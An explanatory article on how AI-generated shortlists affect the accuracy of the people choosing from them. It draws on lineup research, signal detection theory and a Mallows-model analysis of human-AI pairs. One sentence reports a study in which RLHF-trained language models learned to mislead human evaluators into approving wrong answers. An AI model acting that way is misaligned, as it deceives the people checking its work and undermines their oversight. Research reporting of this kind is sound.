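# How AI-generated shortlists affect the accuracy of the people who choose from them

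## What an AI shortlist is and how to measure the chooser's accuracy

An AI shortlist is a set of candidates that an AI system selects and shows to a person, here called the chooser, who makes the final pick. The candidates may be answers to a question, versions of a computer program, possible diagnoses or photographs of faces. Software can generate or search through far more possibilities than a person could review. Accuracy depends on whether the right candidate gets onto the list and whether the chooser picks it. Designers influence both when they decide how many candidates to show, in what order, and how similar the candidates may be. Few experiments have shown people several language-model answers and scored their picks, so much of what researchers know comes from older, similar tasks, such as police lineups and searches of fingerprint and face databases.

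Programmers choose from AI shortlists in best-of-n review, in which AI models produce n answers to one task and a person picks the best. *Worktrees*, a documentation page for the AI code editor Cursor, describes a command that sends the same task, such as repairing an unreliable test, to several models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the code, and the developer picks a winner before applying anything to the main copy. Cursor announced the command in 2026 and said that another agent comments on the results and can merge parts of several answers if the developer asks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar function, according to a company announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

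In preference labelling, people compare model responses and mark which is better, and developers use the marks to train or evaluate models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe how this works on Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The votes feed a widely cited ranking of models.

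To check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name, a passport office uses face recognition software to compare the new photograph with those on file and return the closest matches. An officer then decides whether any of them shows the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using real Australian passport photographs and lists of eight candidates. Ordinary passport officers erred on about half the lists.

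### Coverage and selection accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases in which the correct candidate is on the shortlist. Selection accuracy is the share of correct picks among those cases. Together they give the accuracy of the whole arrangement:

final accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy + (1 − coverage) × outside rate

The outside rate is the share of uncovered cases in which the chooser finds the right answer anyway, from personal knowledge or by further work. The formula requires no assumptions about psychology, because the right candidate is either on the list or not. *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition for systems in which software makes the choice. The outside rate in those systems is zero because the software can only return a candidate from the pool it is given.

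Suppose a short list contains the correct answer in 95% of cases (its coverage), and choosers pick that answer 80% of the time when it is listed (their selection accuracy). If they cannot choose an answer outside the list, their final accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. If a longer list raises coverage to 99%, but having more candidates to weigh lowers selection accuracy to 74%, final accuracy falls to 73.3%. In a thousand cases, the longer list includes the correct answer 40 more times, but choosers fail to pick it when it is listed about 67 more times. Selection accuracy on the longer list would have to be about 76.8% to match the short list's final accuracy.

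Ma and colleagues measured a loss of this kind, though with an automated selector instead of a person. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models, their method of repairing candidates raised coverage, but final accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points. In one example, the correct option, J, appeared once in a pool of eight candidates and a wrong option, A, appeared three times. The selector chose the more common answer, A. A person might have done better or worse on that pool, but more coverage would not have helped, because the pool already contained the correct answer.

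When a designer lengthens a list, part of any fall in selection accuracy may come from harder cases entering the average, rather than from people choosing less well on the cases already covered. The longer list adds cases in which the AI ranked the right answer low, and these may be harder for people too. Comparing choosers on the same cases at both lengths separates the two effects.

The outside rate matters most where coverage is poor. In the example, if choosers could find 20% of the missing answers, accuracy would rise by 1 percentage point with the short list and only 0.2 points with the longer one. Letting people answer from outside the list can also cause errors, since some will do so when the right answer is on it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this with prediction sets, which are sets of possible labels that an AI offers for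 one case. Participants who were free to answer from outside the set found the correct label when the set lacked it less often than they missed it when the set contained it.

### Four outcomes

A chooser who can reject the whole list has four possible outcomes: picking the correct answer, picking a wrong answer, rejecting a list that contains the correct answer, and rejecting a list that doesn't. A wrong pick can happen whether or not the correct answer is on the list.

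| | Right candidate on the list | Right candidate not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks the right candidate | Correct pick | Cannot happen |
| Chooser picks another candidate | Wrong pick | Wrong pick |
| Chooser rejects the list | Missed answer | Correct rejection |

Selection accuracy uses only the left-hand column, so someone who always picks something can score well and still be wrong on every list that lacks the answer. Some experiments cannot detect this problem. In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) showed 100 students sets of six faces, always including one they had seen before, and required a pick each time. That design suited a study of where people look, but it provides no data for the right-hand column.

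Researchers also differ over how to score a correct rejection. White and colleagues count it as a correct response, because an officer who rightly finds no match has done the job. In best-of-n review, a developer who rightly rejects five faulty programs has avoided an error but still has no working program, so the formula above counts the case as a failure unless the developer then writes one. The percentage correct in a face search therefore measures something different from the percentage correct in code review, even when the lists are the same length.

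### Discriminability and the response criterion

One chooser may make more wrong picks than another because they are worse at telling right candidates from wrong ones, or because they are more willing to pick. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each candidate gives the chooser an impression of how well it fits. Right candidates give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong candidates look better than some right ones. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) describes the usual decision rule for a list. The chooser picks the candidate that gives the strongest impression if that impression exceeds some threshold, and otherwise rejects the list.

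Discriminability is how well the chooser tells correct candidates from incorrect ones. In the simplest model, it is d′, the difference between the average impressions of correct and incorrect candidates, divided by the spread of impressions within each group. The response criterion is how strong an impression must be before the chooser picks a candidate. A chooser who lowers it will make more correct picks, but also more wrong picks from lists that lack the answer, even if discriminability stays the same.

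Confusing the two can lead a designer to choose the worse procedure. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, give an example with two ways of asking witnesses to identify a culprit. With procedure A, witnesses pick the guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent suspect 5% of the time; with procedure B, the figures are 60% and 2%. The ratio of correct to false identifications is higher for B (30) than for A (16) because witnesses using B are more cautious. Suppose the police keep A but tell witnesses to pick only when they are quite certain, and the figures drop to 65% and 2%. Procedure A then yields more correct identifications than B for the same rate of false ones.

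A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve makes this comparison across a range of criteria. Each point shows the rate of correct picks (vertical axis) against the rate of false picks (horizontal axis) at one criterion. Experimenters can get several points from one group of people by asking for confidence ratings. They first count every pick, then repeatedly drop the least confident picks and recount until only the most confident remain. If one procedure's curve lies above another's throughout, that procedure gives more correct picks at any given rate of false picks. The area under the curve summarizes a procedure's performance across criteria in a single number.

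Chatbot Arena votes on language-model answers show the same separation between how often people reject every option and how well they tell the options apart. Chen and colleagues model a visitor as voting "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below a threshold, which is the same rule as for rejecting a lineup. They analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. If visitors had become worse at telling the answers apart, that second share should have moved towards one half. Chen and colleagues conclude that people had become harder to please, either because their threshold rose or because they noticed more flaws. Someone who tracked only the rejections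 would have concluded that the models were getting worse.

### How far the police lineup is a guide

A police lineup is the best-studied shortlist task. The police show the witness a photograph of their suspect, who may or may not be guilty, among photographs of several fillers, people of similar appearance whom they know to be innocent. Lineups in the United States usually have five fillers. The witness may pick the suspect, a filler or nobody. As Pennekamp and colleagues explain, picking a filler is fairly harmless because the police will not arrest someone they know to be innocent, but picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because it appears to confirm the police's suspicion.

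The comparison with an AI shortlist holds for the structure of the decision. At most one of several similar candidates is right, the list may not include it, and whoever drew up the list doesn't know whether it does. The chooser has to judge which candidate is best and whether it is good enough. Findings about how the number of candidates or their similarity affects those judgements are reasonable guesses about AI shortlists, but they need checking against direct evidence where it exists.

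The analogy between police lineups and AI shortlists fails on errors, because picking the wrong person from a lineup can be harmless. Wixted and Mickes imagine lineups without the culprit in which 6% of witnesses pick the innocent suspect, 30% pick a filler and 64% pick nobody. The false-alarm rate is 6%, because the fillers are known to be innocent and picks of them don't count. On an AI shortlist, nobody knows in advance that five of the six candidates are wrong. A reviewer can accept any faulty program and an officer can accuse anyone in the photographs, so the same behaviour gives an error rate of 36%. Witnesses who always picked someone would pick the innocent suspect in only one in six fair six-person lineups without the culprit, whereas a chooser who always picked would be wrong on every AI shortlist that lacked the answer. A false-alarm rate from a lineup experiment therefore needs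 its filler picks added back before it can be applied to shortlists.

Lineup researchers disagree about whether to leave filler picks out of ROC curves. Yang and colleagues report the complaint that curves built only from suspect picks ignore much of what witnesses do. For an AI shortlist, the horizontal axis should count every pick from a list that lacks the answer. Even then, when a list does contain the answer, the curve treats picking a wrong item the same as rejecting the whole list, because both only lower the rate of correct picks. A developer who installs a faulty program is usually worse off than one who rejects every program on the list, so experimenters should report these two errors separately.

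A witness compares each face with a memory, and looking longer cannot restore what the memory lacks. Someone choosing from an AI shortlist can usually examine the evidence directly, so the officer can compare two photographs side by side and the developer can run the code. More time or better tools can therefore raise discriminability in ways that cannot be seen in lineup experiments. Real witnesses also usually face only one lineup, while a labeller may judge hundreds of pairs and may grow tired or shift the criterion along the way.

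### What accuracy means when no answer is simply correct

All these measures require a right answer. Face searches and sums have one, but a request for a holiday plan or a difficult email may not. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish tasks with one truth that all labellers share from tasks in which the true label may differ from person to person. Disagreement between labellers is error in the first kind of task, but may be a real difference of opinion in the second. An experimenter therefore has to decide what to score the picks against before reporting a chooser's accuracy on a preference task.

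Agreement with experts is a common measure of a chooser's accuracy. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), three experts judged 100 comparisons of answers from models that search the web. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The other 32% may not be mistakes, because only the user knew what the prompt was for. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied text labelling rather than preferences, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the language models disagreed. When experts disagree this often, a chooser's disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence of error.

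Where a verified outcome exists, it is a firmer measure of the chooser's accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct and compared their verdicts with known answers. After the model was trained on human preferences, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3% on programming problems. The models are old by now, but the method still shows how to find errors that choosers cannot see and that preference votes alone will not reveal. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and models' ratings from human voters had almost no correlation with their scores on one mathematics competition (0.10) and a negative correlation with their scores on another (−0.30). Those voters were judging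 whole answers to their own questions, so they may have picked exactly what they wanted, but their votes are still poor evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

For matters of taste, the fairest standard is probably the preference the chooser would hold after more thought. That preference is hard to observe, but having people judge the same options twice gives some idea of how often a single pick differs from it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of pairs, with 74% agreement where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each person had a settled preference and the same chance of expressing it each time, independently, 68% agreement would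 mean that about 80% of single judgements matched that preference. This estimate rests on ten people and a simple two-way model, but it suggests that even a perfect predictor of people's real preferences would disagree with about one in five of their recorded picks.

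## When a shortlist beats the AI or the person working alone

An AI that can draw up a shortlist can also return the candidate it ranks first. Having a person choose from the shortlist instead improves accuracy only if the person's choice is right more often than the AI's first choice. If the person could have done the task unaided, the shortlist should also make them more accurate than they would be without it. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

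*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models when a person choosing from an algorithm's shortlist is more accurate than either working alone. The algorithm ranks n items, one of which is best, and shows its top k to the person, who picks the one that comes highest in their own ranking. With k = 1 the algorithm makes the whole decision, and with k = n the person does. Both rankings contain errors, so the result depends on how many errors each makes and whether they make the same ones.

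### The Mallows model and a worked case

The Mallows model is a standard way of describing noisy rankings. It counts a ranking's inversions, which are pairs of items in the wrong order, and makes rankings with more inversions less likely. The probability of a ranking π is

P(π) = e^(−φ·d(π)) / Z

where d(π) is the number of inversions, φ is the accuracy parameter and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is 0, all rankings are equally likely. As φ rises, the correct order becomes more and more likely.

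Suppose there are three items, A, B and C, in that order of merit, and the algorithm shows two of them. Both parties have an accuracy parameter of 1, so each extra inversion makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. Then Z = 1 + 2e^(−1) + 2e^(−2) + e^(−3), or 2.056, and the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Inversions | Probability | Items shown if the algorithm has this ranking |
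|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 48.6% | A and B |
| A, C, B | 1 | 17.9% | A and C |
| B, A, C | 1 | 17.9% | A and B |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6.6% | B and C |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6.6% | A and C |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2.4% | B and C |

Either party working alone picks A when A comes first in its ranking, which happens 48.6% + 17.9% = 66.5% of the time.

For the pair, the algorithm shows A and B in 66.5% of cases, A and C in 24.5%, and B and C in the other 9.0%, where the chooser cannot succeed. Adding up the rankings in which A comes before B gives the chooser a 73.1% chance of preferring A to B. The same sum for A and C gives 84.4%. If the two parties' errors are independent, the pair's accuracy is

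0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.693

The person and the AI together find the best item 69.3% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than either does alone. The AI's shortlist includes the best item 91.0% of the time (coverage), and the person picks it in 76.1% of those cases (selection accuracy).

### Good events and bad events

Donahue and colleagues explain the gain by comparing the pair with the algorithm alone. In a "good event", the pair picks the best item although the algorithm ranked something else first. In a "bad event", the algorithm ranked the best item first but the chooser picked another. The pair beats the algorithm if good events are more likely in total than bad ones. In the worked case, good events happen 18.6% of the time and bad events 15.9%.

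The proof pairs each good event with one bad event by swapping two items in both parties' rankings: the best item and the one the algorithm wrongly put first. For example, suppose A is the best item, the algorithm's ranking is C, A, B and the chooser's is B, A, C. The list contains C and A, and the chooser correctly picks A. Swapping A and C changes the rankings to A, C, B and B, C, A. The list still contains A and C, but the chooser now picks C, even though the algorithm ranked A first. Each bad event comes from exactly one good event, so there are equally many of both. If every ranking were equally likely, the two kinds of event would cancel out and the chooser would not improve on the algorithm's accuracy.

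Under the Mallows model, the good and bad events need not cancel. When the list has two items, the best item was second in the algorithm's ranking, so the swap removes exactly one inversion from that ranking. It also moves the best item down the chooser's ranking, which adds at least one inversion there. If both parties have the same accuracy parameter, the bad event is therefore never more probable than its good partner, and in some pairs it is much less probable. This gives the first main result of Donahue and colleagues, that with equal accuracy and independent errors, showing two items out of three or more always beats either party alone. Song, Shahkar and colleagues extended this to every list length between one item and the full set in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025).

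### When the AI's order influences the person

Independence is a strong requirement, because a chooser who sees the AI's order may be influenced by it. Donahue and colleagues represent this anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. Their model measures the chooser's errors partly against the true order and partly, with weight w, against the AI's order. At w = 1, the chooser treats the AI's order as the true one and makes random errors in following it.

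In the worked case, a fully anchored chooser prefers the algorithm's first item to its second 73.1% of the time, whatever the items are. The algorithm puts A first in 66.5% of cases and second in 24.5%, so the pair's accuracy is

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 0.552

At 55.2%, the pair does 11 points worse than the algorithm alone, because the chooser brings no independent information and adds some mistakes. Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either party is, as long as the list holds at least two items and leaves at least one out. Swapping two items in both rankings turns a good event into its bad partner. The chooser's ranking stays just as close to the algorithm's, so it remains equally probable. But the swap improves the algorithm's ranking, which makes that ranking more probable, so every bad event is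 more probable than its good partner.

Even partial anchoring can remove the benefit. In the three-item case, the pair's advantage disappears once the anchoring weight, w, reaches about 0.22. Donahue and colleagues also simulated five items and found that the pair could still gain when w was small and the list was short.

### Why the chooser's accuracy matters more

A better algorithm helps the pair mainly by putting the best item, A, on the list more often. In the worked case, A is already there 91% of the time, so there is little room for improvement. Selection accuracy, which a better chooser would raise, has more room because it is only 76%. A perfect chooser using this algorithm would be right whenever the list included A, which is 91% of the time. If a perfect algorithm always showed A and B, this chooser would pick A only 73% of the time.

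The same holds between the extremes. If one party has an accuracy parameter of 1 and the other has 2, the stronger party is right 86.7% of the time alone. The pair does worse either way. It is right 82.3% of the time if the stronger party chooses from the weaker party's list, and 73.3% if the stronger party draws up the list.

The next table keeps the chooser at 66.5% and varies the algorithm, with independent errors throughout.

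| Algorithm alone | Pair | Better party alone |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (random ranking) | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| 58.7% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 66.5% | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| 86.7% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| 100% | 73.1% | 100% |

The chooser and the algorithm together are more accurate than either alone only when the algorithm's own accuracy is between 58.7% and 70.4%. The algorithm can therefore be up to about 4 points more accurate than this chooser before the pair does worse than the algorithm alone. If the algorithm's accuracy is instead fixed at 66.5%, a chooser can be up to about 8 points more accurate than the algorithm and still gain from the list.

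Donahue and colleagues describe the pair's accuracy as always rising with the algorithm's, but their formula gives a peak of about 73.5% and then a slight fall, which appears in the last two rows. The fall occurs because a perfect algorithm always shows A with B, its closest rival. A slightly worse algorithm sometimes shows C instead of B, which makes the person's choice easier.

### When the AI is much stronger than its reviewer

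In the table row where the algorithm is right 86.7% of the time, human review lowers accuracy by more than 13 points. The chooser corrects a wrong answer in 8.7% of cases but rejects a right one in 22.1%. This happens even without anchoring, laziness or misplaced trust, because the algorithm leaves few errors to correct and the chooser has many chances to reject a right answer. If accuracy is the only aim, such an AI should return only its first choice, at least on the kinds of case where its lead is this large.

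Experiments on human-AI teams broadly fit this prediction, though most did not use shortlists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. The combination beat the better party alone by 0.46 standard deviations (Hedges' g) when the human was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of that meta-analysis, puts the average difference from the better party alone at −0.35 across 171 comparisons, although combinations did beat people working alone. Results varied widely between studies, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

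In the lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw a model's judgements were right only 76% of the time. The model was right 90% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its judgements.

People using an AI can still outperform it even when it is more accurate than they are alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the AI outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers using it generally outperformed both. To do so, they must have corrected more of the AI's errors than they introduced. Under the model, this is possible only if people's errors are concentrated on different cases from the AI's, or if people can tell when to leave its answer alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives a similar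 condition using different mathematics. It also reports a "dominance trap" in clinical datasets where the AI performed very well.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the pair succeeds only by finding the single best item. Often the second-best program or holiday plan is nearly as good, so Song and colleagues also consider the case where several items have some value. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and agree on the order of the items that have value, the person still chooses better from a shortlist than alone.

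Song and colleagues also find that when only one item matters, the most helpful algorithm puts that item first and ranks the others from worst to best. For the chooser in the worked case, always showing A and C would give 84.4% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for A and B. No real system could do this reliably without already knowing the answer, but the result shows that an algorithm's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much it helps a chooser.

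Another limitation is that the independent chooser ignores the information the AI's ranking could provide. A sensible person who knew that the AI was right 87% of the time would usually take its first choice. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models an employer who sees a ranking of job candidates and also knows which of them already have jobs. As the ranking becomes more accurate, the employer should search less far down it, and eventually take the top candidate every time. Hiding the order from choosers protects their independence but also prevents them from deferring to the AI's first choice.

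### Tests with people

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested shortlists under conditions close to those in which the model predicts a gain, using 3,957 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Unaided committees of three people, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI, Anthropic's Sonnet, was right 65.3% of the time. Other committees saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. They were right 61.7% of the time, which was no better than the unaided committees and worse than the AI.

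Even without assistance, people and the model in this study tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.41, and the list seems to have strengthened the overlap. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with the list, while on questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Lists that lacked the right answer may explain some of the fall, but people also missed right answers that were on the list. When the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, compared with at least a third of the time if they had picked at random. People couldn't see the AI's ranking, so perhaps the rationale for its first choice was more persuasive, or the same features of the question misled both people and the model.

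The overall average is less informative than these figures because the drop on one set of 300 factual questions is enough to account for the whole decline. Accuracy on that set fell by 26.3 points with the list, but the AI that wrote the candidate answers could not search the web, while the version scored on its own could. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparisons between conditions do not establish cause.

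In an earlier experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Individuals were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% with the list, while the AI was right 37.7% of the time. The lead over the AI is about two responses out of 366, too small to be evidence of complementarity. The list raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is a form of anchoring.

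The most favourable result comes from a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two different AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen suggestion was right 59.4% of the time. At least one of the two suggestions was right 77.6% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which is better than teams could have done by picking the correct suggestion whenever there was one, because they could also give their own answer.

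The three-item model would instead predict that a chooser who is right 42.8% of the time would reduce an algorithm's accuracy from 59.4% to about 51%. But the model assumes that people use the same ranking whether they work alone or from a list. This assumption fails for trivia players because they have to recall an answer when working alone but only have to recognize one when given suggestions. When they did not know the answer, they identified a correct suggestion 83.3% of the time. The format also helped, since players committed to a guess before seeing the AI's, and the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI had different strengths.

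Best-of-n review is closer to the trivia game in this respect. A developer who could not have written a program may still be able to run five versions and see which one works. The developer's success rate at writing such programs is therefore a poor guide to whether to let them choose. It is better to compare their picks with the AI's first choices on the same tasks.

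## Choosing how many candidates to show

Adding candidates to a shortlist can raise coverage and never lowers it, because every earlier candidate stays on the list. But selection accuracy tends to fall, because an added candidate may be wrong yet look better to the chooser than the right one. The gains in coverage usually shrink as the list grows, because a good AI puts the right answer near the top if it finds it at all. Past some length, adding another candidate lowers final accuracy because it loses more correct picks than it gains.

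### Picking the strongest of m options

Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much selection accuracy falls. Suppose that exactly one of m options is right, and that the chooser has to pick one and takes whichever gives the strongest impression. Selection accuracy is then

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where the integral runs over every value of x, from minus infinity to infinity. Here x is the strength of the impression that the right candidate gives, on a scale where wrong candidates average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Right candidates have the same spread but average d′, the chooser's discriminability. The function φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, so φ(x − d′) is the relative likelihood that the right candidate gives an impression of strength x. Φ(x) is the share of that bell curve lying below x, which is the chance that any one wrong candidate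 gives a weaker impression than x. Raising it to the power m − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong candidates do. The formula is a special case of a lineup model in Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, with equal spreads and no option to reject the lineup.

For a chooser with a d′ of 1.5, a right candidate of average strength (x = 1.5) beats any one wrong candidate 93.3% of the time, all of three wrong candidates 81.3% of the time (0.933³) and all of seven 61.6% of the time (0.933⁷). Some right candidates are weaker than average and lose more often, so the full integral gives lower figures of 85.6% with two options, 70.2% with four and 55.3% with eight. This chooser is better than the average eyewitness. Across 22 earlier studies, Kaesler and colleagues estimated an average discriminability of 0.91 for people who saw the whole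 lineup at once.

A longer list improves final accuracy only if coverage rises by a larger factor than selection accuracy falls. For a chooser with a d′ of 1.5, selection accuracy falls by a factor of 1.22 when the list grows from two candidates to four, and by a factor of 1.27 when it grows from four to eight. If two candidates cover 60% of cases, four must cover more than 73% to improve final accuracy. Because coverage cannot exceed 100%, four candidates cannot do better than two once two cover more than 82% of cases, and eight cannot do better than four once four cover more than 79%. Similarly, if the AI's first choice is right more than 85.6% of the time, this chooser will do worse choosing between two candidates than accepting the first.

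The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical AI whose coverage rises from 60% to 82%, and compares this chooser with a much better one.

| Candidates shown | Coverage | Selection accuracy, d′ = 1.5 | Final accuracy, d′ = 1.5 | Selection accuracy, d′ = 3 | Final accuracy, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 85.6% | 51.3% | 98.3% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 75% | 70.2% | 52.6% | 95.6% | 71.7% |
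| 8 | 82% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 91.8% | 75.3% |

With the same AI, the weaker chooser does best with four candidates and the stronger one with eight. A developer who can run tests on each program can therefore use a longer list than one who only reads the code.

The formula makes three strong assumptions: that every wrong candidate is equally plausible, that the impressions are independent of each other, and that only one candidate is right. The last is true of a face search but often false in best-of-n review, where several programs may work. Suppose instead that each answer has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, and that d′ is again 1.5. A chooser who takes the strongest answer is right 40% of the time with one answer, 57% with two, 73% with four and 84% with eight. More answers help because the added ones may also be right, and right answers tend to look better than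 wrong ones. Real gains will be smaller, since a model's answers to the same task often share a mistake. On tasks where wrong answers tend to look better than right ones, longer lists make the final pick worse.

### What happens when police add fillers

Most direct tests of list length use police lineups, so applying their results to written answers or programs is an extrapolation. The most comprehensive study, *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* (Juncu and Fitzgerald, 2021), combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants. In larger lineups, witnesses were less likely to pick an innocent suspect but also less likely to pick a guilty one.

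The signal detection model explains why innocent suspects are less likely to be picked from larger lineups. Suppose the culprit is absent and witnesses pick the face that best matches their memory, provided the match exceeds a fixed threshold of 1.5. They pick somebody from 19% of three-person lineups, 34% of six-person lineups and 56% of twelve-person lineups. But in a fair lineup these picks are split equally among the suspect and the fillers, so the suspect is picked from only 6.2%, 5.7% and 4.7% of lineups, respectively.

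Juncu and Fitzgerald find that many police forces should use more fillers in their lineups, at least if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one. A smaller lineup is better only when the suspect is very likely to be guilty or a false identification does little harm. This advice doesn't apply to AI shortlists, where every wrong pick counts as an error.

*The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail to count every wrong pick. Participants watched a video of four football hooligans attacking a rival fan, then saw four lineups, one for each attacker. In two of the lineups, an innocent lookalike replaced the attacker. The first experiment (1,537 people) compared lineups of three and six, and the second (1,596 people) compared lineups of two and five. The fillers for the smaller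 lineups came at random from the same pool, so particular faces could not explain the difference in results. The table gives the results for people who saw all the faces together.

| Lineup size | Picked the culprit when present | Picked the innocent suspect when culprit absent | Picked anyone when culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 18% | 43% |
| 6 | 37% | 11% | 44% |
| 2 | 55% | 26% | 38% |
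| 5 | 41% | 15% | 44% |

With the larger lineups, people picked the culprit less often and were at least as likely to pick somebody when the culprit was absent. The larger lineups therefore had no advantage by the measure that matters for an AI shortlist, although they did have one by the measure that matters to the police. *Lineup Size and Number of Cues*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, also found fewer correct identifications as lineups grew from 6 people to 24.

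### Why researchers disagree about discriminability

In these studies, people picked suspects less often from larger lineups, but the results differ on whether people also became worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. Wooten and colleagues (2020), in *The number of fillers may not matter*, randomly assigned 10,433 people to see either a single suspect (a showup) or a lineup of 3, 6, 9 or 12. People were better at telling the guilty from the innocent with lineups than with showups, but increasing the lineup beyond three didn't change how well they did this. It only made them less likely to choose the suspect, guilty or innocent.

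Akan (2018), in *The effect of lineup size on eyewitness identification accuracy*, found with two very different designs that showups were worse than six-person lineups, but that the number of fillers had no effect on discriminability. In one design, 4,401 people each watched one video and saw one lineup. In the other, 105 people were tested repeatedly using 60 still photographs.

Menne and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that people detect the culprit less well in larger lineups. Their model assumes that a witness who detects the culprit always picks the right face, and that one who doesn't may guess. A guess is right one time in three in a three-person lineup and one time in six in a six-person lineup. The model also allows for suspects who stand out unfairly and for witnesses who can tell that the culprit is absent. After removing the lucky guesses, they found that witnesses detected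 the culprit less often in the larger lineups and guessed more often. They suggest that the extra faces may take attention away from the culprit's face.

These findings are compatible, because the two kinds of model handle competition from wrong candidates differently. In signal detection theory, a larger lineup makes it more likely that some filler will seem a better match than the culprit, so correct picks fall even if d′ stays the same. In the detection model, a witness who detects the culprit never picks a filler, so errors caused by competition appear as a lower detection rate. Suppose d′ is 1.5 at both sizes and people have to pick. The formula gives 76.6% correct picks with three options and 61.4% with six. Fitting a simple detect-or-guess model to the same scores would show detection falling from 65% to 54%. The decline that Menne and colleagues measured could therefore reflect competition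 alone, without any loss of attention or memory.

Another reason ROC curves hide the loss is that, when they use only suspect picks, adding fillers lowers both the correct picks and the false ones. Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, simulated 10,000 witnesses for each type of lineup. The curves for fair lineups of 3, 6 and 12 overlapped, but those for the larger lineups ended sooner. Kaesler and colleagues add that the curve for a fair lineup of n people must stop at a false-pick rate of 1/n, and that curves for different sizes can differ in shape even when memory is equally good. Comparing the areas under the curves is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether extra faces have affected memory.

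*Designing police lineups to maximize memory performance* (Seale-Carlisle, Wetmore and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which lineup size made a large difference to people's picks but no clear difference to discriminability. The analysis included 1,938 people who watched video lineups of either six or nine people. Correct identifications fell from 33% with six people to 24% with nine, and the estimated rate of innocent-suspect identifications fell from 11% to 7%. The area under the curve did not differ significantly. d′ was slightly higher for nine people under one signal detection model and slightly higher for six under another, but neither model fitted the data well.

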